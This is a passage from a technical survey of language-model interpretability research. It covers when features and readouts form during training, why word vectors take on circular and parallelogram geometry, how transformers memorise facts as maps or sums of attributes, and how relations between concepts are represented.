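The shares don't show how large an effect is, so a feature with a share of 0.99 could still have a small effect. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand and estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. The results show that some features lose influence while others gain it, but not that a detector for "woman" became a detector for a category.

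In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some features also became less tied to one language. After 6 billion tokens, it had a separate feature for the main verb in English. The ten most influential features for number agreement overlapped slightly less between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 55 billion tokens, but much more by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared concerned punctuation and brackets.

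### Fifty features from the first 1 per cent

In *Features have life history. And we should care* (May 2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues proposed that about 50 features, largely fixed in the first 1 per cent of training, form a scaffold for much of what develops later. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in four layers of each model, and matched features whose activity rose and fell on the same tokens. They called a feature a "carrier" if its matches held at four or more of the six checkpoints after the first, and found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

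At step 1,000, 73 per cent of the smaller model's carriers and 59 per cent of the larger model's already existed. By the end of training, 64 per cent of all active features in the smaller model and 53 per cent in the larger were linked to a carrier, directly or through other features. Two features are linked if the broader one is active on many of the tokens that activate the narrower one, and more often than chance would predict. This overlap doesn't show that the broader feature helped to create the narrower one.

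Removing all 51 carriers from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90. Removing 49 features with similarly wide links but shorter histories raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where removing carriers raised the loss by 0.52 and removing the comparison features raised it by 0.14.

The early date follows partly from the definition, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four of the six checkpoints, as the definition requires. Stecher and colleagues report that a stricter rule, which counts only features present at every checkpoint, strengthens their case because all of those features existed at step 1,000. But step 1,000 is one of the checkpoints, so the rule guarantees this result.

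The carriers with the largest effect are also hard to describe as concepts. Nineteen of the 51 have unclear labels, and many respond to encoding errors or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91, about as much as removing all 51. Removing the other 32, which include a feature for sentence openings such as "Although" and "However", raised it by 0.001. Some features clearly last from the first 1 per cent of training to the end, but the evidence that they organise later concepts is weak and comes from two small models.

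The tokens that activate a carrier settle long before its direction does. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of Pythia-160M's final carriers with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, roughly as much as it does when the carriers are removed. A feature can thus respond to the right tokens early, while its direction still has to change before later layers can use it.

### Common words settle before rare ones

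The embeddings at the network's input and the readout at its output also take time to develop. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied both in 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They ranked pairs of words by the distance between their vectors and compared this ranking with people's ratings of how similar the words are. They measured distances within one checkpoint at a time, so later movement of the whole arrangement of vectors doesn't affect the comparison.

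Pythia's agreement with people's similarity ratings neared its final level within 10,000 steps, or 7 per cent of training. Its agreement with grammatical groupings, such as parts of speech and classes of verbs, mostly peaked about 15 per cent of the way through training and then declined slightly. OLMo gave similar results, except that its agreement with parts of speech kept rising.

The finished embeddings matched people's ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", much better than ratings of association, as between "car" and "road". The correlations were 0.56 and 0.21, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for the older GloVe vectors.

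Most words kept some trace of their random initial arrangement. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances between words in each group before and after training. Only the 100 most common words had lost all correlation with their initial arrangement. The other 900 are still common compared with the rest of the vocabulary, so rare words probably keep more of theirs.

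A likely reason is that a token's embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the text for that training step. In Pythia's training, "the" occurs in every step, while a token that appears once per ten million tokens occurs in about one step in five. Each occurrence changes a less common word's vector more, but not enough to fully make up for there being fewer occurrences.

Embeddings keep moving after agreement with the similarity ratings levels off. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was still learning what these nouns mean. The similarity ratings cover only single-token words, which tend to be common, so agreement may level off later for rarer words.

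### The right hidden state with the wrong answer

Many studies date an ability by when it first appears in the model's output, but the output also depends on the readout, which starts out random too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B. At step 1,000, the model gives "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the final checkpoint's readout is applied to the hidden state from step 1,000, "are" gets the higher logit.

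He and colleagues call this a readout swap. The choice between the two words depends on the sign of

h·(W_are − W_is)

and a swap changes the two readout rows while *h* stays fixed. Suppose that *h* is (3, 1) after a plural subject and (3, −1) after a singular one, so the second entry tells them apart. If the difference between the rows is (−0.2, 0.1), the results are −0.5 and −0.7, and the model chooses "is" both times. If the difference later becomes (0, 0.5), the results are 0.5 and −0.5, and both choices are right. A linear probe could have read the second entry correctly from the start.

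Similarly, at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe identified the subject as singular or plural with 93 per cent accuracy, but the model's own readout favoured the right verb only 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both reached 100 per cent.

He and colleagues also applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the hidden states from step 512, and none did better than chance. The hidden states probably had to change as well as the readout, because they held the information in a form that those readouts couldn't use.

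On 320 prompts like the one about the keys, the final readout raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states from 80 to 92.5 per cent. But when He and colleagues rotated the whole final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy dropped to 56.6 per cent. The rotation preserves the rows' arrangement relative to each other, so that arrangement alone can't explain the gain.

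Tests on ordinary text give better evidence that the readout lags. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 for those from step 512. However, English made up only 2.3 per cent of the tokens, and the best swaps lowered the loss on English by just 0.05 and 0.06. Pythia trained mostly on English, so the lag may mainly affect text that is rare in its training data, though the languages also differ in script and in how the tokeniser splits them.

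### When the readout reorganises

To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to its rows instead of to hidden states. This requires only the saved weights and no input text. They measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including in decoder norms and directions, and looked for a period when all six were large.

In all three Pythia models studied, this period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. Twenty of the 21 crosscoders fitted to Pythia gave the same result. The changes in OLMo-2-7B peaked between 1 and 3 per cent, but this peak was not clearly different from chance (p = 0.12).

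The readout of Pythia-160M also began to reflect meaning around this time. He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, from the readout rows alone. The typical probe was at chance before pretraining and reached 87 per cent by the end. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, and 33 of them showed their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Excluding a word from the test set if the probe's training set contained a variant of it, such as "Dog" for "dog", lowered the final figure to 84 per cent but did not change the early rise.

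Many middle-layer features start to form in the same period. Their timing may be related to the readout's, because the gradient that reaches the hidden states passes through the readout, and the readout's gradient depends on the hidden states.

### What the learning rate changes

He and colleagues then tested whether the readout's speed of learning affects these dates. They trained models with 31 million weights on 10 billion tokens, using the same initial weights and the same text in the same order. Three of the models differed only in the readout's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps. A probe predicted which of four classes, from common to rare, the next token would belong to, and He and colleagues compared its accuracy with the model's own.

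| Readout learning rate | Typical step at which readout features peak | Model catches up with probe by | Loss at 0.27 billion tokens, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of baseline | 128 | Step 2,048 | +0.88 |
| Baseline | 64 | Step 1,024 | 0 |
| Four times baseline | 32 | Step 1,024 | −1.20 |

A faster readout developed earlier and gave a much lower early loss, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. A developer who compared these models after 0.27 billion tokens could wrongly conclude that one would end up much better than another. In a fourth model, halving the warm-up period did not change when the readout features typically peaked.

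This is good evidence that the readout's learning rate can affect how early in training an ability shows up in the output. But each setting had only one run, and the readout held 42 per cent of the weights in these models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. Changing the readout's learning rate also changed how the hidden states developed, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the readout's effect.

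### How far to trust dates from outputs

Dates based on outputs are least certain in about the first 1 per cent of training, when the readout is being reorganised. This reorganisation overlaps with the periods when models with different seeds grow apart and when the probabilities of correct grammatical endings level off. Output-based dates correctly describe when the predictions change, but the hidden states may have held some of the information earlier. Dates based on middle-layer features or attention patterns don't have this problem, because neither measurement uses the readout.

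After the reorganisation, hidden states usually work best with their own readout or one from a neighbouring checkpoint, so the choice of readout should have less effect on later dates. However, some gaps between probes and outputs remain at the end of training. For example, the verb after "The author that admires the senators" should agree with "author". On sentences of this kind, a probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B always identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model favours the right verb only 75 per cent of the time.

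## Why predicting text produces a geometry of meaning, 2024 to 2026

Studies of checkpoints show when a model's vectors become arranged by meaning, but not why. The loss rewards only good predictions, and a model could in principle predict well with vectors that point in unrelated directions. Theorists can now derive much of the structure in word vectors like word2vec's from the statistics of text. Structure is harder to explain when a model learns from long contexts that occur only once, or when it memorises isolated facts that it could simply look up.

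### Which part of the table a model keeps

Levy and Goldberg's proof that word2vec's dot products approach the PMI table assumes more dimensions than real vectors have. A real model can therefore learn only an approximation of the table, and the proof doesn't say which one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its loss with a simpler function that matches it when the dot products are small, gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose the weights so that every pair of words counts equally. Training then amounts to approximating a table with the entries

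M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)]

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it is very close to the PMI if their association is weak. For "coffee" and "cup" in the earlier example, the entry is 0.0008 / 0.0006, or 1.33, while the PMI is 1.61. If two words never occur together, the entry is −2 rather than the PMI's minus infinity, so such pairs can't dominate the fit.

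An eigenvector of this table is a list *v*, with one number per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table: Mv = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. The whole table is a sum of such patterns,

M = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

so the patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of it. Karkada and colleagues proved that a model with *d* dimensions learns the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Apart from a rotation of the whole arrangement, which changes no distance or angle, the coordinates of word *i* are √λ₁·v₁(i), √λ₂·v₂(i) and so on.

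The model also learns these patterns one after another, strongest first. If the vectors start out very small, with a squared size of *s²* along a given eigenvector, the model learns that eigenvector after a time of about

t = (1/λ)·ln(λ/s²)

With *s²* = 0.0001, an eigenvalue of 4 gives a time of 2.6 and an eigenvalue of 1 gives 9.2. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model learned much as word2vec did and ended with similar vectors. Each of the leading patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. The theorem is exact only for the simplified model. When the weights of the pairs vary freely, nobody knows in general which approximation training finds.

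### Why the months form a circle

Inside language models, the vectors for the months lie in a circle and those for historical years lie along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both shapes from one regularity in text. How often two months occur together, for example, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so April and May are about as closely associated as September and October. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the strength of their association about the same.

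Four seasons are enough to show how a circle follows. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons on either side, and 0.1 with the opposite one. The table of similarities then has these eigenvectors:

| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

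The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The next two are copies of each other shifted by one season, so they have the same eigenvalue, 0.9. Scaled to length one and multiplied by √0.9, they put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector moves winter and summer up by 0.27 and spring and autumn down by 0.27, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

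The numbers 1, 0, −1, 0 are the cosine at steps of a quarter turn, and 0, 1, 0, −1 are the sine. Karkada and colleagues proved that evenly spaced points on any cycle also give a sine or cosine wave along each direction. On Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. If the decline is gradual, the wave that repeats twice a year has about half the amplitude of the one that repeats once. The two dimensions with the largest eigenvalues therefore show a circle, and further dimensions add ripples like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting curve.

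A range of years has a beginning and an end, so the waves that represent it form an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line.

Word vectors computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia had the predicted shapes, and so did Gemma 2 2B's hidden states for prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. For the 48 contiguous US states, values along the leading directions changed gradually across the map, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns whole texts into vectors.

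Some of the deviations have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. The word vector for "May" is out of place because the word has another meaning, and in Gemma this distortion fades if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, partly because its simplest version assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, and real tables have many. Its proofs also don't cover transformers. The evidence from Gemma is a resemblance between shapes, which doesn't by itself show that word-pair statistics produced them.

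### Removing the evidence about months

The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months occur together. They set the entry for every pair of months in the Wikipedia table to the value expected by chance, then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe the change as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, though they altered the table and not the text.

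Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The months again came out in order in a much smaller table of only the 12 months and ten seasonal words, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

A rough calculation shows why the change had so little effect. Suppose 2,000 words are seasonal, and the entry for any two of them is 0.1 times the cosine of the angle between their dates. The once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of 2,000 × 0.1 / 2, or 100. The part of the table covering only the 12 months has a largest eigenvalue of 12 × 0.1 / 2, or 0.6, and deleting it can't shift any eigenvalue of the whole table by more than 0.6. The wave therefore hardly changes, and each month still has its place on it.

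This works only if the vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. With enough dimensions, a model could reproduce the altered table exactly, and the missing associations would stay missing. With fewer, it has to rely on patterns that many words share, and those patterns fill in the missing associations. Karkada and colleagues tested this only on word vectors, so we don't yet know whether a language model trained on text without such sentences would also arrange the months in a circle.

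### Why analogies form parallelograms

A similar argument explains why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal or whether it is female. They assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The ratio inside the PMI is then a product with one factor per attribute.

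Suppose that the factor for royalty is 1.6 if two words match and 0.4 if they don't, and that the factor for gender is 1.2 or 0.8. With the neighbour "prince", which is royal and male, four words have these values:

| Word | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 | 0.65 |
| man | 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 | −0.73 |
| queen | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 | 0.25 |
| woman | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | −1.14 |

The PMI of "king" is higher than that of "man" by ln 4, or 1.39, and the PMI of "queen" is higher than that of "woman" by the same amount, because the gender factor cancels. The two differences are equal for every neighbour, so the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", and the four words form an exact parallelogram. Without the logarithm, the differences are unequal, at 1.44 and 0.96.

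The logarithm also simplifies the table, because with *n* attributes the PMI table has at most *n* + 1 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, and each attribute contributes separately to a word's coordinates. Without the logarithm, the table of ratios has extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as royal and female together, and these break the parallelogram once the vectors have enough dimensions to include them. Korchinski and colleagues tested this prediction on Wikipedia with Mikolov's analogy questions. Accuracy was always higher with the logarithm, and it levelled off as they added dimensions.

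Earlier researchers had found that analogies still hold when they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The theory explains this the same way it explains the circle of months. In a vocabulary of 2ⁿ words, deleting these pairs changes the eigenvalues by at most about √(2ⁿ), while the eigenvalues grow in proportion to 2ⁿ. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly fell.

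Linzen's tests showed that real word vectors are much less regular than this. Attributes in real language are not independent, and Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out hierarchies of attributes and words with several senses. But the theory may explain the uneven scores on Gladkova's test. Being plural is an attribute of thousands of words and affects the words around them in similar ways. No such attribute distinguishes "sofa" from "couch", so there is no reason to expect a constant step between synonyms.

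### From pairs of words to whole contexts

A language model predicts a word from everything before it, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the table of word pairs with one that has a row for every word and a column for every distinct context. Each entry starts as 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does, and then the column's average is subtracted. They argue that training splits this table into patterns, much as word2vec does with its own, and learns the strongest patterns first. In a toy corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by a name, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

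In this theory, two contexts get similar vectors because the same words can follow them. To prove this, Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that the model can assign any vector to any context, so their proof ignores the words inside the context and what a transformer can compute from them.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, approaches the problem from the side of the words. For models with a softmax readout, Wang supplies the proof that Levy and Goldberg lacked, that training brings similar words together. Under certain conditions, the distance between two tokens' vectors tracks how much the contexts of the two tokens differ, with an error of up to

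√(ε/p)

Here ε is how far the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, and *p* is the frequency of the rarer token. The measure of difference runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee adds nothing for tokens whose frequency is below ε. Even when ε is only 0.01, just a few words, such as "the" and "of", are frequent enough for the guarantee to apply. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the rank correlation between distance and difference in context was 0.79. Training therefore seems to produce far more order than the proof guarantees.

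### Contexts that occur only once

In a real corpus, a context of several hundred tokens almost never recurs, so the model is trained on only one continuation of it. "San Francisco is famous for its" may be followed by "beaches" in one document and "restaurants" in another, and a table that treated this phrase as the whole context would link the two words. But the hundreds of tokens before the phrase differ between the documents, and the full contexts have no next word in common.

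A theory called neural collapse describes classifiers trained to almost zero loss on examples that each have a single label. If all labels are equally common, it predicts that the final hidden states for each label shrink to a single point, and that the points for different labels end up equally far apart. With *K* labels, the cosine between any two points is −1/(K − 1), or −0.14 for eight labels. In an image classifier, cars would be as far from trucks as from dogs. If language models behaved this way, contexts that lead to "tuna" would be as far from those that lead to "salmon" as from those that lead to "treaty".

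Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with artificial languages. The simplest had 800 examples. Each context had three tokens: an ID number that occurred only once, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of circle, square, triangle or star. The next token was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Because each label was a single token, nothing in the labels themselves made "red circle" more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

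Zhao and colleagues compared the final hidden states of every pair of examples to test whether their similarity reflected meaning, in this case shared colour and shape, or only whether the labels were identical. After 30 passes through the data, similarity depended on colour and shape, and in some models its correlation with the number of shared attributes was close to 1. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the hidden states had moved towards equal spacing. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so limited model capacity doesn't explain the early pattern.

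The same two stages appeared in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the tokens in a context and scales the sum to length one. In this model, one can see where the early order comes from. If all shades are equally common, "dark red" occurs in about 133 examples, combined with all four shapes. Gradient steps move the vectors of both "dark red" and "light red" towards the readout rows of the four red labels, so the two shades become similar although they never occur together. An ID number gets a gradient from only one example per pass, so its vector changes much less.

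Equal spacing takes longer in this model because colour and shape alone can't produce it. If all shades of a colour share one vector and all varieties of a shape share another, the eight sums of a colour and a shape span at most five dimensions. Eight equally spaced points need seven, so the model also has to use the ID numbers. Zhao and colleagues proved, under some assumptions about the starting weights, that the first gradient step moves the model towards the semantic arrangement, and that the solutions with the lowest loss are equally spaced. Without the scaling to length one, the model keeps the semantic arrangement.

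Two richer languages gave similar results. In one, the subject and verb together determined the category of the object. In the other, nested brackets formed a tree, and whether an earlier token determined the last token's category depended on the earlier token's position in that tree. Semantic order again appeared early and weakened later, but it weakened less than in the simpler language. In the language with brackets, narrow models kept much of the semantic order to the end.

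### Whether the order would fade in real pretraining

The early stage seems likely to occur in real language models too, because it only requires different contexts to share tokens. Even a context that appears only once consists mostly of common words.

The later fading is much less likely to carry over to ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues trained for thousands of passes, whereas pretraining usually goes through most of its text once or a few times, and they leave open what happens when every example is new. Neural collapse also describes models whose loss is almost zero, but the loss on real text stays well above zero because many words could reasonably come next. Vocabulary size is another obstacle, because at most *d* + 1 points can be equally far apart in *d* dimensions. GPT-2 small therefore has room for 769 such points, but its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

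Some short contexts do recur in real text. The first few tokens of a document may appear in many other documents with different continuations, which would link words in the way Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe. These positions are a tiny share of all predictions, and nobody knows whether they much affect the arrangement of the rest.

Measurements on Pythia don't suggest a collapse either. The agreement between its word vectors and people's similarity ratings levelled off early in training. This evidence is indirect because it concerns embeddings. In the models trained on artificial languages, the collapse was strongest near the readout, and semantic order could remain visible in earlier layers.

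### Facts stored as a map

Some facts a model learns follow no pattern, such as which city is the capital of which country. Researchers often assume that a network stores such facts in a lookup table. Each item *u* has a random vector Φ(u), and a weight matrix *W* is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all linked pairs. The logit of *v* after *u* is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), which is high only if the pair is in the table. The vectors themselves contain no information about which items are linked.

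*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers often arrange their vectors more like a map than a table. The distance between two items' vectors reflects the number of links between the items, even if they never occurred together in training.

The main test used a network of links with many separate paths of equal length leading out from one centre. The model learned every link, in both directions, as a separate fact, and it also learned the routes from the centre to 75 per cent of the endpoints. It then had to name the first item on the route from the centre to one of the remaining endpoints.

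This should be very hard with a lookup table. On a path of ten links, the model would have to look up the item before the endpoint, then the item before that, and so on, without writing out any of the steps. The loss falls only when the whole chain is correct, so the gradient provides almost no guidance until then. Yet transformers succeeded on networks with up to 50,000 items, in some cases with 100 per cent accuracy, even when their training on routes covered only the first item. Mamba, which has no attention, also succeeded.

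The model succeeded because items on the same path had vectors that were close together. It only had to choose the neighbour of the centre that was closest to the endpoint, which takes a single comparison instead of the chain of ten lookups the task seems to require.

A path of three items, A–B–C, shows how separate links can produce such distances. A table of these links has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, including for A and C. Its leading eigenvector is (0.5, 0.71, 0.5), with an eigenvalue of 1.41. If a model keeps only this eigenvector, the entry for A and B becomes 1.41 × 0.5 × 0.71, or 0.5. The entry for A and C becomes 1.41 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.35, although the two never occurred together. Dropping the other eigenvectors associates items two links apart, much as compression restored the associations between months.

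### Why the usual explanations fail

The model could have stored the same facts in a lookup table, so something must favour the map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Practice at finding routes creates the map | A map also formed in models trained only on single links |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | Vectors of about 400 numbers leave room for some 160,000 facts, more than the task needs; with frozen embeddings, the same small networks did learn lookup tables |
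| A lookup table is harder to find by gradient descent | On small networks of links, a lookup table formed in 2 steps and a map took about 100 |
| A map is more compact | If there are about as many links as items, a lookup table is at most twice as complex |

The evidence against practice is particularly strong. A model that had learned only the links could be trained to name the first item for some endpoints, and could then name it for others. The evidence on speed and compactness is more limited because it comes from small or sparse networks of links. A large set of facts with many links per item might favour a map simply because a map takes less space.

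To find out where the map comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a model that has only embeddings, which also serve as its readout. It learned just a few leading eigenvectors of the network of links. This happened with vectors of 100 numbers, more than there were items, and without a penalty on large weights or training on longer routes. Earlier theories had attributed the result to such a penalty, to longer routes or to a shortage of dimensions. The proof of why the model learns only these eigenvectors is incomplete.

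This small model's maps were neater than those of transformers, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix a map with a lookup table. The small model has no layer that could store a lookup table, so it can't show why the map tends to predominate in networks that could use either.

### When memorising leaves no map

A map doesn't always form. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained transformers on networks of 60 items to name an item that follows a given one. All the transformers learned this almost perfectly. Reddy and colleagues then compared the distances between the final hidden states with the number of links between the items.

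| Network of links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One-way ring | 0.04 |
| One-way chain | 0.04 |
| Three links per item | 0.33 |
| Small world: mostly near neighbours, some distant links, all two-way | 0.63 |

The number of links is a poor measure to compare with the distance between vectors on a one-way ring, because vector distance is the same in both directions. Going from one item to the next takes one link, and going back takes 59. The chain doesn't have this problem, but its correlation was just as low.

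Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to how interchangeable the items are. If the task treats many items alike, many arrangements of vectors solve it equally well, and nothing favours the one that matches the network. Interchangeability alone can't explain the difference, since the months are interchangeable in much the same way and their vectors still form a circle.

The example of the seasons suggests another condition, which is that different items must resemble each other to some degree. If each season resembled only itself, the similarities would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and all four eigenvalues would be 1. No pair of eigenvectors would stand out, and the seasons would be equally far apart. A one-way chain is similar, because each item has a single successor that it shares with no other item. Neural collapse also predicts equal spacing in this situation. In the small-world network,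 by contrast, nearby items have neighbours in common.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on links in both directions, which gives items two links apart a common neighbour, and found this important for their large networks. But shared neighbours may not be the whole explanation. Reddy and colleagues also trained on two-way versions of all their networks, to confirm that link direction was not the main cause.

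Vectors can be ordered even when the correlation is low. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that some models place linked items far apart and items two links apart close together. This happens in models with several layers, or with separate embeddings and readouts. The arrangement is regular and comes from negative eigenvalues of the table of links, but comparing distances would largely miss it.

### Facts as sums of attributes

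Most real facts are less isolated than single links. A person has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and shares each with many other people. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied an artificial version in which each of *N* subjects has one randomly assigned attribute for each of *R* relations. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store all these facts by making each subject's vector a sum of its attributes' vectors. A small MLP then selects the requested attribute.

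The length of the vectors only has to grow in proportion to R·log N, so squaring the number of subjects doubles it. In earlier theories, where the vectors are random, the number of attention or MLP weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Storing the facts in the embedding table instead takes a similar total number of weights, but it lets the rest of the network be small.

Transformers trained on such facts learned solutions of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP of a trained model and replaced the subjects' vectors with vectors suited to an entirely new set of facts. The model answered questions about the new facts without retraining. An MLP that stored the old facts could not have done this, so the MLP must have learned a general method of selecting attributes.

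The same theory gives a reason why questions that chain facts together, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?", are difficult. If the model can't write down intermediate answers, it needs either an MLP large enough to store all the facts or subject vectors that hold the answer to every possible chain. With ten relations and three steps, that is 1,000 answers per subject. If the model can write each intermediate answer into the text, vectors only slightly longer than those for single facts are enough.

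These results come almost entirely from artificial facts whose subjects are single tokens. Many real names take several tokens, so a language model would have to build such a sum in its hidden states. Ravfogel and colleagues have made only preliminary tests of this in pretrained models.

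## How relations between concepts are represented, 2023 to 2026

A sum of attribute vectors can describe one person, but it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and neither can a sum of word2vec vectors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the ways a network could distinguish them.

### Ways to combine features

One option is to multiply each vector by a matrix that depends on its role. If *x* did the biting and *y* was bitten, the network stores

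r = Ax + By

Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "man" is (0, 1, 0, 0), *A* leaves a vector unchanged, and *B* swaps its first two entries with its last two. "The dog bit the man" is then *A*·dog + *B*·man = (1, 0, 0, 1), and "the man bit the dog" is *A*·man + *B*·dog = (0, 1, 1, 0). A later layer can recover who was bitten by taking the dot product with *B*·dog and *B*·man. Attention does something similar when a head copies information from an earlier token through a matrix. Applying such matrices repeatedly could encode a tree, with a different vector for each position in a nested sentence.

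A sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors would probably find four features for the two concepts, since "dog" points in one direction as the biter and in another as the bitten. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features, and warn that they could mislead researchers who try to steer a model. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's hidden state to each token's own:

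h′ᵢ = hᵢ + A·hᵢ₋₁

If *v* is the direction for toxic content, a probe trained on a harmless word that follows a toxic one will find *Av*. Subtracting *Av* everywhere leaves *v* in place, and *v* may have more influence on the next word. The best direction for detecting a property could therefore be a poor one for changing it. This explanation is speculative, though several groups had already reported gaps between how well a direction detects a property and how well it changes it.

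A network could also mark related tokens with a shared tag. A tag that only marks two tokens as "the second pair" would have no meaning of its own, so researchers looking for meaningful features could miss it. Wattenberg and Viégas call relational information missed in this way "dark matter".

### One matrix per relation

Some relations, such as which city is the capital of which country, hold whatever the text is about, and a model stores them in its weights. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single matrix and a shift could reproduce how a model recalls them. In "Miles Davis plays the", let *s* be the hidden state at "Davis" in a middle layer and *F(s)* the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Near a known subject *s₀*,

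F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

where *W* holds the rate at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of *s*. An example with single numbers shows the limits of this. If F(s) = s², the approximation around 3 is 6s − 9. At 3.1 it gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61, but at 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. Such an approximation always works close to its starting point, so the test is whether it works for other subjects. Hernandez and colleagues averaged *W* and *b* over eight subjects, scaled *W* up because the map responded too weakly to differences between subjects, and applied the result to new ones.

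"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" (2023) tested whether a linear map could reproduce a model's answers from its internal representation of the subject. The tests covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It did worst where the answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested reproduced more than 6 per cent of those answers.

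The researchers also tested the map causally by running it backwards. To make the model continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar", they computed the change in *s* that should turn the output for Davis into that for Cat Stevens. Such edits tended to succeed for the relations that the map predicted well, with a correlation of 0.84.

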